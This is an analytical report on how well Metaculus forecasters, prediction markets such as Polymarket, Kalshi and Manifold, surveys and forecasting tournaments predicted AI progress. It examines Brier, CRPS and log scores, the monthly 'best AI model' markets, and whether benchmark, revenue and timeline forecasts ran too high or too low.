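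A Brier score depends partly on how often the events in a category happen, so a higher score for AI does not by itself mean that people forecast AI badly. Someone who knows only the base rate and always predicts it scores 0.048 if 5% of the events happen and 0.24 if 40% do. But base rates explain only about 0.02 of the 0.11 gap between AI and all questions. The base-rate score is about 0.21 for Metaculus questions in general, as calculated earlier, and 0.232 for the AI category.

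Difficulty is harder to adjust for. It is easier to predict whether a company will release a model it has already announced than whether anyone will break a benchmark record within a year, even if both questions have a base rate of 40%. Metaculus suspected that AI questions were harder than most. Comparing one crowd's scores on two sets of questions can't confirm this, because harder questions and worse forecasting both worsen the scores.

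Comparing two forecasts on the same questions controls for difficulty. Metaculus' algorithm, which used only the users' forecasts and past records, scored only slightly better than the community prediction across all subjects (0.120 against 0.126, where lower is better). The gap was larger in the narrow AI category (0.168 against 0.237) and on Metaculus' wider set of AI questions (0.182 against 0.207). At least some of the community's poor score on AI therefore came from how the site combined forecasts rather than from the difficulty of the questions. People who quote "Metaculus" on AI usually quote the community prediction, which was the less accurate of the two on these questions.

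### What the numeric questions add

Metaculus' review also covered 88 numeric questions with 13,683 forecasts. On these, users draw a probability distribution over a range of possible answers. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It first rescales the range so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then calculates

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where y is the true answer, F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if that is true and 0 if it isn't. The expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the answer be at most x?" The CRPS averages it over every possible x, so lower is better.

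Suppose a question asks for the best score on an AI test scored from 0 to 100, and a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 60. Her CRPS is 0.017 if the answer is 50 and 0.267 if it is 80. Someone who spreads his probability evenly over the whole scale gets 0.083 if the answer is 50 and 0.173 if it is 80, so he does worse than her when she is roughly right and better when she is confidently wrong. If a forecaster puts all her probability on one number, her CRPS is the size of her error as a fraction of the scale.

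On numeric questions, the community's average CRPS was 0.096, the same score as a single guess that is off by 9.6% of the range. Spreading probability evenly over every range would have scored 0.172. Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could change the result, and the crowd did as badly as this baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples. The numeric questions are therefore much better evidence than the yes-or-no questions that the crowd knew something about AI.

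It is less clear how much the crowd knew. Metaculus wrote that forecasters did considerably better on numeric questions, but the scores, 0.096 for numeric questions and 0.207 for yes-or-no ones, are not directly comparable, because a CRPS includes many easy thresholds far from any plausible answer. Measured against the baselines, the crowd's error was 44% lower on numeric questions and 17% lower on yes-or-no ones. Even this comparison favours the numeric questions, because their baseline, a flat distribution, is easy to beat. For example, if the record on a test is 90 and the question allows any answer from 0 to 100, a forecaster can beat the baseline just by knowing that records don't fall.

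The algorithm did slightly worse than the community on numeric questions, scoring 0.103 against 0.096. A co-author of the review explained in its comments that the community was overconfident on its worst numeric AI questions and that the algorithm made the error larger. This overconfidence fits the 2021 finding that only two of 16 answers fell inside the crowd's 50% ranges.

### The AI progress tournament

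In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress, which Metaculus gathered through a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy published an analysis in July 2023 that represents its author's views, not the foundation's. The analysis scored the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed, between four months and two years before the answer date.

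All 69 questions were numeric and were scored with a version of the log score, which takes the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the true answer, relative to a flat distribution. A flat forecast scores zero, and higher scores are better. The tournament average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. In base-2 logarithms, this means the tournament forecasts typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times the density of a flat forecast, compared with about 4.5 times for all numeric questions on the site.

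The author concluded that Metaculus narrowly beat chance and did worse than usual despite the prizes. Having to forecast further ahead may explain part of the gap, since 32 of the tournament's 69 questions closed more than a year before their answer date, which is unusual on Metaculus.

The average also depends heavily on a few questions. The two worst scores, −8.07 and −5.67, came from questions about how much graphics-card performance a dollar would buy. Forecasters did not foresee the shortage that drove up card prices in 2021. Removing these two questions raises the average to 0.93, while removing the four best scores lowers it to 0.37. Two of those four came from questions about the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the record stayed at the lowest answer allowed. The median, 0.868, is a more stable summary.

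About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution. This isn't necessarily a poor result, because even perfect forecasters lose to a flat distribution fairly often, when unlikely outcomes occur. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives the actual result a higher probability than a flat forecast does only two times in three.

Open Philanthropy tested for bias by checking where each answer fell in the forecast distribution. It found no bias towards faster or slower progress across all 69 questions, but it found errors in opposite directions when it separated them by type. The averages and counts below come from its question-level data. With calibrated forecasts, a quarter of each type's answers should fall in each of the last two columns.

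| Type of question | Questions | Average log score | Progress faster than top quartile | Progress slower than bottom quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 32 | 0.79 | 15 | 7 |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 1.00 | 0 | 9 |
| Computing power | 10 | −0.60 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 1.21 | 0 | 3 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error could be due to chance.

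Metaculus forecasters often predicted benchmark scores too close to the existing record. For example, one question was about the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of detecting objects in images. When the question closed four months earlier, the forecast gave a 50% chance to the narrow range from 57.3 to 57.6. A new system then reached 58.7, an improvement typical of previous years. Forecasters overestimated the number of research papers, expecting rapid growth to continue. They predicted about 9,600 new papers on language processing over a year in which 8,066 appeared.

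The author doubted that these results show AI improving surprisingly fast on tests while its wider effects lag behind, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is also less solid than one from 32 unrelated questions would be, because its 32 questions cover only 13 tests and indices, many of them at two or three dates.

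The analysis found no link between accuracy and horizon, but it could easily have missed one. The 95% range for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points a day, or about 0.7 points either way over a year. An extra year might therefore have made no difference or eliminated the forecasters' entire advantage over a flat distribution. Accuracy also did not rise with the number of forecasters. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and the author suspected that adding more people beyond about 25 helps very little.

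Open Philanthropy also looked at an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, with leading forecasters and AI safety experts. They scored 1.766 on 11 numeric questions, much better than the tournament's 0.701. On 23 yes-or-no questions, the fitted calibration slope was about 2.1, with a 95% range from 1.0 to 6.9. If the true slope was 2.1, events these forecasters put at 70% had an 85% chance, so they were too cautious. But with so few questions, they may have been well calibrated.

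### Questions resolved since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a comparable score for the Metaculus crowd on AI questions that resolved from 2024 to 2026. Metaculus has recently focused on testing AI systems as forecasters. Its synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) draws on 11 of its own analyses, all about how well these systems forecast questions on many subjects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It studied large language models but also scored the Metaculus crowd on 568 yes-or-no questions on all subjects that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The community's Brier score was 0.084, close to the 0.092 in the table above for forecasts at resolution. Spiro therefore probably used late forecasts, so the score should not be compared with the 0.207 for AI questions.

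Spiro also measured the crowd's average error by subject, subtracting the outcome from the forecast. The crowd's probabilities were on average 25 points too high on 16 technology questions that resolved before November 2022, and 8 points too low on eight that resolved later. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for overconfidence about technology, but warns that the change could be noise. Eight questions are too few to tell whether the crowd tended to forecast too high or too low. If one event that happened had not, the later forecasts would have averaged 4 points too high instead of 8 points too low. The technology category also includes questions unrelated to AI, so other evidence is needed to show which way forecasts about AI have erred since 2023.

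Even a full score for recent years would leave out the most quoted forecasts, which are about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the community's median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that no such forecast has resolved, and that people who are well calibrated on whether a system will pass a given test score within a year may be badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general. The tournament forecasts covered at most about two years, and even over that span they often stayed too close to existing benchmark records.

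## How AI questions resolved on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold

Nobody appears to have published a calibration score for AI questions alone on Polymarket, Kalshi or Manifold. News reports, archive sites and copies of Polymarket's own pages preserve some AI prices and some outcomes, but seldom both for the same contract. These records can show how a few popular AI markets behaved, especially the monthly markets on which company has the best model, but not whether AI prices in general are calibrated.

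### Contracts with a dated price and a known outcome

The table below includes a contract if it is about AI, a source gives its price at least a week before anyone knew the answer, and a record shows how the exchange settled it. The one-week rule excludes later prices, which would make the markets look better at forecasting than they are.

Two contracts qualify, both on Polymarket. Polyguana's archive page *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?* gives the price history and outcome of one. The price of the other comes from a copy of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of July?*, and its outcome comes from Orrery's *Will Z.ai have the best AI model at the end of July*.

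| Contract | Price | Date of price | Money traded | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has the top model on 28 February 2025 | 20% | 30 January 2025 | $677,000 | No | 0.04 |
| Z.ai has the best model on 31 July 2026 | 1% | mid-June 2026 | $7,000 by mid-June | No | 0.0001 |

The average Brier score of 0.02 is almost no evidence of good calibration, because it comes from only two contracts, both on companies that traders expected to lose and that did lose. The prices implied 0.21 wins in total and, if they were accurate, a 79% chance that neither company would win. The table has no contract priced above 50%, so it can't be used to test whether favourites win as often as their prices imply.

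With so few contracts, slightly loosening the rule for including them changes the average score a great deal. In early August 2025, Polymarket gave a 75% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the 10th, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. OpenAI released it on the 7th. Including this contract raises the average score to 0.034. That same month, a trader bet against OpenAI having the top model when the price implied about a 73% chance that it would, and OpenAI did not have the top model. The date of that trade is unknown, but including it would raise the average to 0.16.

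The sample isn't random either. Journalists quote surprising prices, usually before the outcome is known. On 10 October 2026, for example, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* told investors that the figure was too high to ignore. Other records begin too late. Struct's *AI model scores 90 on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025*, about a test of very hard mathematics problems, shows traders selling "no" at 99.9 cents around the time the deadline passed.

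Archive sites can also make late prices look like foresight. Polyguana says the crowd "called" the February 2025 result because the price of the OpenAI contract implied a 99.95% chance of "no" just before settlement. But the yes price was 20% about a month before settlement and still 15.5% a day before, and only fell to 0.05% by an hour before.

### The monthly "best AI model" events

Polymarket's most regular AI question, repeated most months, is which company will have the best model at the end of the month. The winner depends on the ranking at Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Each company has its own contract, and only one can pay out.

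The winners in the table come from Polyguana and Orrery for February 2025 and from the trading site Accrue for the later months. Accrue's pages cover August to November 2025 and January and February 2026, starting with *Which company has best AI model end of August?* All the Accrue events used the unadjusted ranking except September's, which used a version that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

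| End of | Winner | Contracts | Contracts with no trading | Money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI | not recorded | not recorded | $1.3 million on xAI |
| August 2025 | Google | 12 | not recorded | $7.5 million |
| September 2025 | Google | 23 | 11 | $0.3 million |
| October 2025 | Google | 23 | 11 | $4.7 million |
| November 2025 | Google | 15 | 6 | $7.5 million |
| January 2026 | Google | 25 | 14 | $29.0 million |
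| February 2026 | Anthropic | 25 | 14 | $22.5 million |

A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have done fairly well by assuming that the current leader would stay in front. The leader kept its place in three of the table's four month-to-month comparisons. Anyone who claims that these markets are skilful should therefore show that the markets beat this rule, not just that their favourites usually win.

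The surviving prices are not enough to work out how often the favourite a month before the deadline went on to win. Four events have a price for the favourite from two to seven weeks before the deadline, but each price comes from a report or a page copy made while the event was still open.

| End of | Date of price | Favourite | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 January | Google, 83% | OpenAI, 13% |
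| June 2026 | mid-May | Anthropic, 70% | Google, 21% |
| July 2026 | mid-June | Anthropic, 84% | Google, 8% |
| October 2026 | 13 October | Google, 70% | Anthropic, 23% |

The January prices come from a post by Mousterou (2025), the June prices from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, and the October prices from a Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

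Even if we knew the outcomes, these four forecasts would tell us little about calibration. If the prices were right and the events independent, about three of the four favourites should have won, and there was a 34% chance that all four would. Only one win or none would be strong evidence against the prices, because the chance of that was about 4%. Detecting a ten-point error at prices around 70 cents requires about 170 independent contracts, as calculated earlier, which would take about 14 years to collect at one event a month.

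The favourites' prices average 77%, and leaders kept their place three times in four, so the prices look plausible. But a trader who always bet on the current leader would have arrived at similar prices.

The June 2026 event shows how such a price can develop. In mid-March Anthropic's chance was about 46% and Google's about 29%, according to Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*. By mid-May Anthropic was at 70%, and in mid-June a list of trades on Struct had it at 93%. (The March figures need care. Polyguana's page lists Anthropic at 54 cents and DeepSeek at 97, which can't both be chances of winning. They appear to be prices for "no", because subtracting each company's figure from 100 gives chances that add up to 97%.)

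A leader's price tends to climb like this whenever no rival releases a better model, because each quiet week leaves rivals less time to do so. If the prices are calibrated, occasional sharp falls offset the slow climbs. Leaders would therefore look underpriced in a study that covered only quiet months, and overpriced in one that covered only months with a big release.

Some of those changes were large. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou recorded a 1% chance that xAI's Grok would top the ranking at the end of that month. xAI won the February event eight weeks later. In 2026, Google won in January and lost to Anthropic in February. Both cases show that the top of the ranking can change quickly, so a leader's price a month ahead shouldn't be close to 100%. Neither can be scored as an error, because the 1% was for the end of January and no month-ahead price for February 2026 is on record.

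Trading volume in these events is a poor guide to how much thought went into the forecast. In January 2026, traders put $7.5 million into the Meituan contract and $7.3 million into the Mistral contract, together just over half the event's total. Google's winning contract accounted for 6%. In November, Mistral's contract had more than three times the volume of Google's. Some of this volume may come from traders buying "no" at 99 cents or more on companies with almost no chance of winning, to collect a small, nearly certain profit. Such trades keep those companies' prices low, but they don't help anyone judge whether Google or Anthropic is more likely to win.

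### The swing around GPT-5

The largest reversal with some record of prices came in August 2025. Traders had correctly expected OpenAI to launch GPT-5 soon, and it did so on 7 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Many also expected GPT-5 to take first place in the Arena ranking by the end of the month, but Google's contract paid out instead.

Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices that some of the most successful traders in the OpenAI contract paid. One bought "no" at 27 cents, which implies that OpenAI had about a 73% chance at the time. Others bought "yes" at 16, 24, 39 and 52 cents. These prices vary widely for a single contract, but the list has no dates, so it can't show exactly when the price fell.

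An article carried by Magzter describes a bet on the same question at Kalshi. In early August, Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the month's best AI and made $10,000 within hours, as other bettors came to agree with him.

If the $10,000 was profit from his $4,500 stake alone, he ended up with $14,500, and since no contract can sell for more than a dollar, he must have paid an average of 31 cents or less per contract. Kalshi's price before the swing therefore implied that Gemini had less than a one-in-three chance. That is consistent with the 73% for OpenAI on Polymarket, which suggests that traders on both exchanges made the same error.

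One beaten favourite proves little, as with Hong in Wisconsin, but traders could have avoided the mistake of August 2025 because the ranking was public and McCoy needed no inside information to see that others had misread it. The correction took only hours, which is consistent with Hanson's argument about informed traders. McCoy had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of 2025 and made $170,000, about 5% of that amount, so correcting AI prices could be profitable.

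The episode looks better or worse depending on the scoring method. A price of 73% for OpenAI scores 0.54, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%. Averaging the price over every hour of the month would make a few hours of error hardly affect the result, but someone who acted on the price that morning would have relied on the 73% figure alone.

The attention the event drew may have been part of the problem. It collected 3,467 comments on Polymarket, compared with 130 for October's event and 61 for November's. A launch attracts many people who know the company's name but haven't checked the ranking, and they can briefly outweigh those who have.

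### Contracts on Arena scores

Polymarket also lists contracts on how high the top Arena score will go. The scores work much like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, voters should prefer its answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 57% for a 50-point lead, 64% for 100 points and 76% for 200.

Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five thresholds for 2026. In early June, the 1500 contract had already settled as yes and the other four were still open. Any model that reaches 1600 has also passed 1550, so subtracting the price for one threshold from the price for the next lower threshold gives the market's estimate of the chance that the year's highest score will fall between the two.

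| Threshold | Price of "yes" | Highest score of 2026 | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | below 1550 | 73.5% |
| 1550 | 26.5% | 1550 to 1599 | 13.5% |
| 1600 | 13.0% | 1600 to 1649 | 2.5% |
| 1650 | 10.5% | 1650 to 1699 | 2.0% |
| 1700 | 8.5% | 1700 or above | 8.5% |

Together these prices make little sense. They imply that a score above 1700 is more than three times as likely as one between 1600 and 1649, and that a model that reaches 1600 has a 65% chance of reaching 1700. The top contracts were probably overpriced, or nobody had bothered to correct them by trading, although someone might believe in a sudden leap past the range in between. Only $5,000 had been traded on the 1700 contract and $95,000 on all five. Comparing prices in this way can expose a bad price years before an AI question resolves.

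Bettors were more interested in how a particular model would score on its debut. In June 2026, contracts on the debut score of Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model had drawn about $280,000 across three thresholds. A list on Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 15 or later?* shows "yes" at 100% for 1520 and 1530 and "no" at 100% for 1540, which places the score between 1530 and 1539. That left the record within 20 points of 1550, a level traders had given a 26.5% chance earlier in the month. That estimate may prove too low, but one contract can't establish that, whichever way it settles.

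Neither group of contracts can go into the table of scored questions. The debut prices date from when the answer was already almost certain, and the open thresholds had no outcome when Accrue recorded their prices. The 1500 contract has an outcome but no dated earlier price.

### How counting contracts flatters a market

Even with every price from the monthly events, an analyst could get a misleadingly good score by treating each company's contract as a separate question.

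Take an event with 25 contracts, in which the favourite trades at 70% and the other 24 share the remaining 30% equally, at 1.25% each. If the favourite wins, the average Brier score over the contracts is

(0.3² + 24 × 0.0125²) / 25 ≈ 0.004.

If the favourite loses, one of the outsiders wins, and the average is

(0.7² + 0.9875² + 23 × 0.0125²) / 25 ≈ 0.059.

Even when the favourite loses, the market's average Brier score across the 25 contracts looks very good beside the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the event is scored as one question about whether the favourite wins, the market's 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. If 70% is exactly right, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.21 on the single question and 0.02 across the 25 contracts.

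The score is low because 23 or 24 of the companies were never likely to win. Someone with no knowledge who gave each of the 25 contracts a 4% chance would score 0.038.

Many of the contracts are placeholders such as "Company A", which Polymarket creates in case it needs to add a competitor later. In January 2026, 14 of the 25 contracts were placeholders or a catch-all "other", and none of them had been traded. Across the five monthly events for which Accrue lists every contract, 56 of 111 were untraded. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each of the 11 real companies in January the same probability would score 0.083 on those 11 contracts. Including the 14 untraded contracts at a price of zero would improve her score to 0.036, even though her forecasts for the real companies hadn't changed.

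The six events from August 2025 to February 2026 in the table of winners had 123 contracts, of which six resolved yes. A program that priced all of them at zero would have a Brier score of 0.049. Metaculus' crowd scored 0.207 on AI questions, so a careless reader would conclude that the program was four times better, even though it would have given every eventual winner no chance.

Calibration charts have the same weakness. In a 25-contract event with one strong favourite, the other 24 contracts are priced near zero, and nearly all of them resolve no. A chart that counts contracts will therefore show most of its points close to the diagonal, even if favourites priced at 70% win only half the time.

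An analyst can avoid this by giving each event equal weight. Scoring only the favourite is simple but ignores whether the market gave the eventual winner 25% or 1%. The log score of the winner's price accounts for this. In the example, it is 0.36 if the 70% favourite wins and 4.38 if a 1.25% outsider does, and adding placeholders at a price of zero doesn't change it.

Weighting by event doesn't remove the double counting between related events mentioned earlier. At the end of December 2025, Polymarket had three related events with 45 contracts in total: one on the top model in the adjusted ranking, one on the second-best model, which Google won, and one on the best model at the end of the year. The last was the largest, with $31.1 million traded according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*.

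### Accuracy figures for whole platforms

The exchanges and several outsiders have published accuracy figures for these sites, but the figures described here cover either all subjects or just elections, with no separate results for AI questions.

Kalshi spokesperson Jack Such said in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* that the company's markets, including those on AI progress, are "extremely efficient", but gave no score to support this. The example was a market that gave Gemini a 58% chance of being the best AI at the end of 2025, and a single price can't show efficiency.

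Manifold reports a Brier score of 0.174 on its calibration page, which Mantic reproduces. Every hour, the site samples 2% of all past trades on resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. The sample at the time held about 90,000 trades. Sampling by trade gives more weight to heavily traded questions and to the periods when each question is traded most, which often come when news is about to settle it. Manifold reports that calibration stops improving once a question has between 10 and 20 traders.

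*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an outside analysis, checked prices at set points while each question was open. It found that "yes" prices were about 8 points too high early on, 6 points too high at the halfway point and 1 point too high near the end. Prices on the most heavily traded questions were no more accurate than others, and early on they were less accurate. A site can therefore look well calibrated on average while overpricing "yes" for most of the time a question is open. If AI questions show the same bias, it matters more for them than for questions on most subjects, because so many stay open for years. However, the analysis covered Manifold as a whole, and people may write and trade AI questions differently.

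*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on 64 questions that appeared on both. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. The 64 questions were not a random sample, and the comparison gives no separate result for AI.

The most direct scores for the real-money exchanges are from the 2024 US election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored daily prices in the seven battleground states over the last month of the campaign. The state scores average 0.167 for Polymarket and 0.182 for Kalshi, and both exchanges beat the poll-based models in every state. But Polymarket's scores ranged from 0.084 to 0.250 across states, even though the questions were of the same kind and covered the same month. If difficulty can produce a threefold range among such similar questions, a platform's average over all subjects is weak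 evidence of its accuracy on AI questions.

That study also found that Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little trading, were less accurate. Someone who bet on control of the House according to FiveThirtyEight's model would have made 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's. The small contracts on Arena scores are more like the district markets than the presidential ones.

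Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, compared Polymarket and Kalshi with Hypermind, an older prediction market that published the report. Across 1,141 resolved markets, with prices grouped into bands five percentage points wide, Hypermind's prices differed from the observed frequencies by less than one point on average. Even perfect prices would show an average gap of about four points by luck alone if the markets were 1,141 independent yes-or-no questions spread evenly over the bands. The gap was most likely smaller because many prices were close to zero, as happens when markets have several possible answers and each answer counts separately.

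Le found that calibration varies with subject and horizon, which is another reason not to apply any of these figures to AI. His model, which uses those two factors and trade size, accounts for 87% of the variation in calibration slopes on Kalshi. It accounts for 72% when predicting groups of trades that he left out when fitting it.

The data for an AI-only score probably already exist. A developer called wasabipesto runs Brier.fyi, which tracks the accuracy of Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The site replaced wasabipesto's earlier project, which collected data from all four platforms but missed some of it. An analyst could select the AI events from such a collection and score each one once, using its prices 30 days before the deadline. That would answer the question about monthly favourites, although there would still be few separate events.

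## Do forecasters expect AI to advance too fast or too slowly?

Too few AI markets have resolved to show in which direction their prices are usually wrong, but surveys, forecasting contests and Metaculus provide more evidence about what people expect of AI. The direction of error depends on whether people are forecasting benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), AI's effects in the world, such as revenue, or the date when very general AI will arrive.

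### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest ran a survey, rather than a prediction market, asking people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of the year. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, 421 people took part, most of whom AI Digest had reached through X and its own monthly newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with this background and these views seem more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

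Half of the survey covered five benchmarks. The last column below shows the actual improvement divided by the improvement the median respondent expected, so a figure above 1 means AI advanced faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
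| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of human experts.)

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so these are not five independent tests.

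The respondents' written reasons help explain the two clearest errors. Some thought Cybench was hard, and many expected laboratories not to report high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that laboratories were working hard to raise their scores and that progress is usually quick once scores on a benchmark start rising. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and isn't sure why the result fell short of the forecasts.

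The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck, because it pooled two groups whose errors partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, raising the record score from 2% to about 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after. The first group's median forecast was about 30% below the final result, and the second group's was about 10% above it.

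Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it. That is far better than the Metaculus crowd did in 2021, when its 50% ranges contained the answer in only two of 16 cases. However, only about four in ten of the people who answered a benchmark question gave a valid range.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting benchmark results a year ahead as those who expected it later. The small difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

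Forecasters who were even more confident of rapid AI progress did overestimate it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent within about a year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. Whether forecasts for 2025 were too fast or too slow therefore depends partly on who made them.

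### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Earlier forecasters more often underestimated AI progress. In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Hypermind also runs a prediction market, but participants in this contest submitted probability distributions. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the records as of 30 June 2022.

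Forecasters underestimated progress most on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model scored 6.9% when they made their forecasts. They expected the record to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than expected, but progress in resisting images designed to fool a model was slower.

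The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved, raising the record from about 7%. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, so this well-known example counts as underestimating AI rather than overestimating it only because of one paper's publication date. Even with the later date, the forecast would have described AI progress poorly, since it gave almost no chance to a result that was about to appear.

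Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could submit, which made some forecasts look more confident than the people who made them. Steinhardt doubts that this explains much of the error on MATH. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast that had no such limit. The 50.3% that models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

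A year later, people who had seen the surprise did better. MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with Steinhardt himself and above every other group. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, and Metaculus' forecasts were very similar. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. One crowd's bias in one year may therefore be a poor guide to the bias of a different crowd, or of the same people after a surprise.

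The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a larger comparison. It brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The table, with figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened.

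| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people expected too much of climate technology. They predicted that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed, so general pessimism about technology probably doesn't explain their errors on AI. One cause of those errors was that some forecasters didn't know about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record score on the MATH benchmark would pass 55% in 2024, apparently because most didn't know that a model had just reached 50%.

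All four AI outcomes depended on the same leap in language models, so they amount to little more than one large surprise. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those unrelated to AI, individual participants failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat that rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and one of its benchmark forecasts soon proved too low or nearly so. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5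 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median, and a further gain of more than 24 minutes in the nearly eight months left in the year would exceed the other two.

An experienced forecaster also seems to have underestimated AI progress that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January, and the one about task length already looked clearly too low by early March.

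Forecasters had also underestimated benchmark scores in the Metaculus tournament described earlier. But on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions up to 2021, the crowd expected more developments than actually happened.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made their largest error on revenue. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence included the actual figure.

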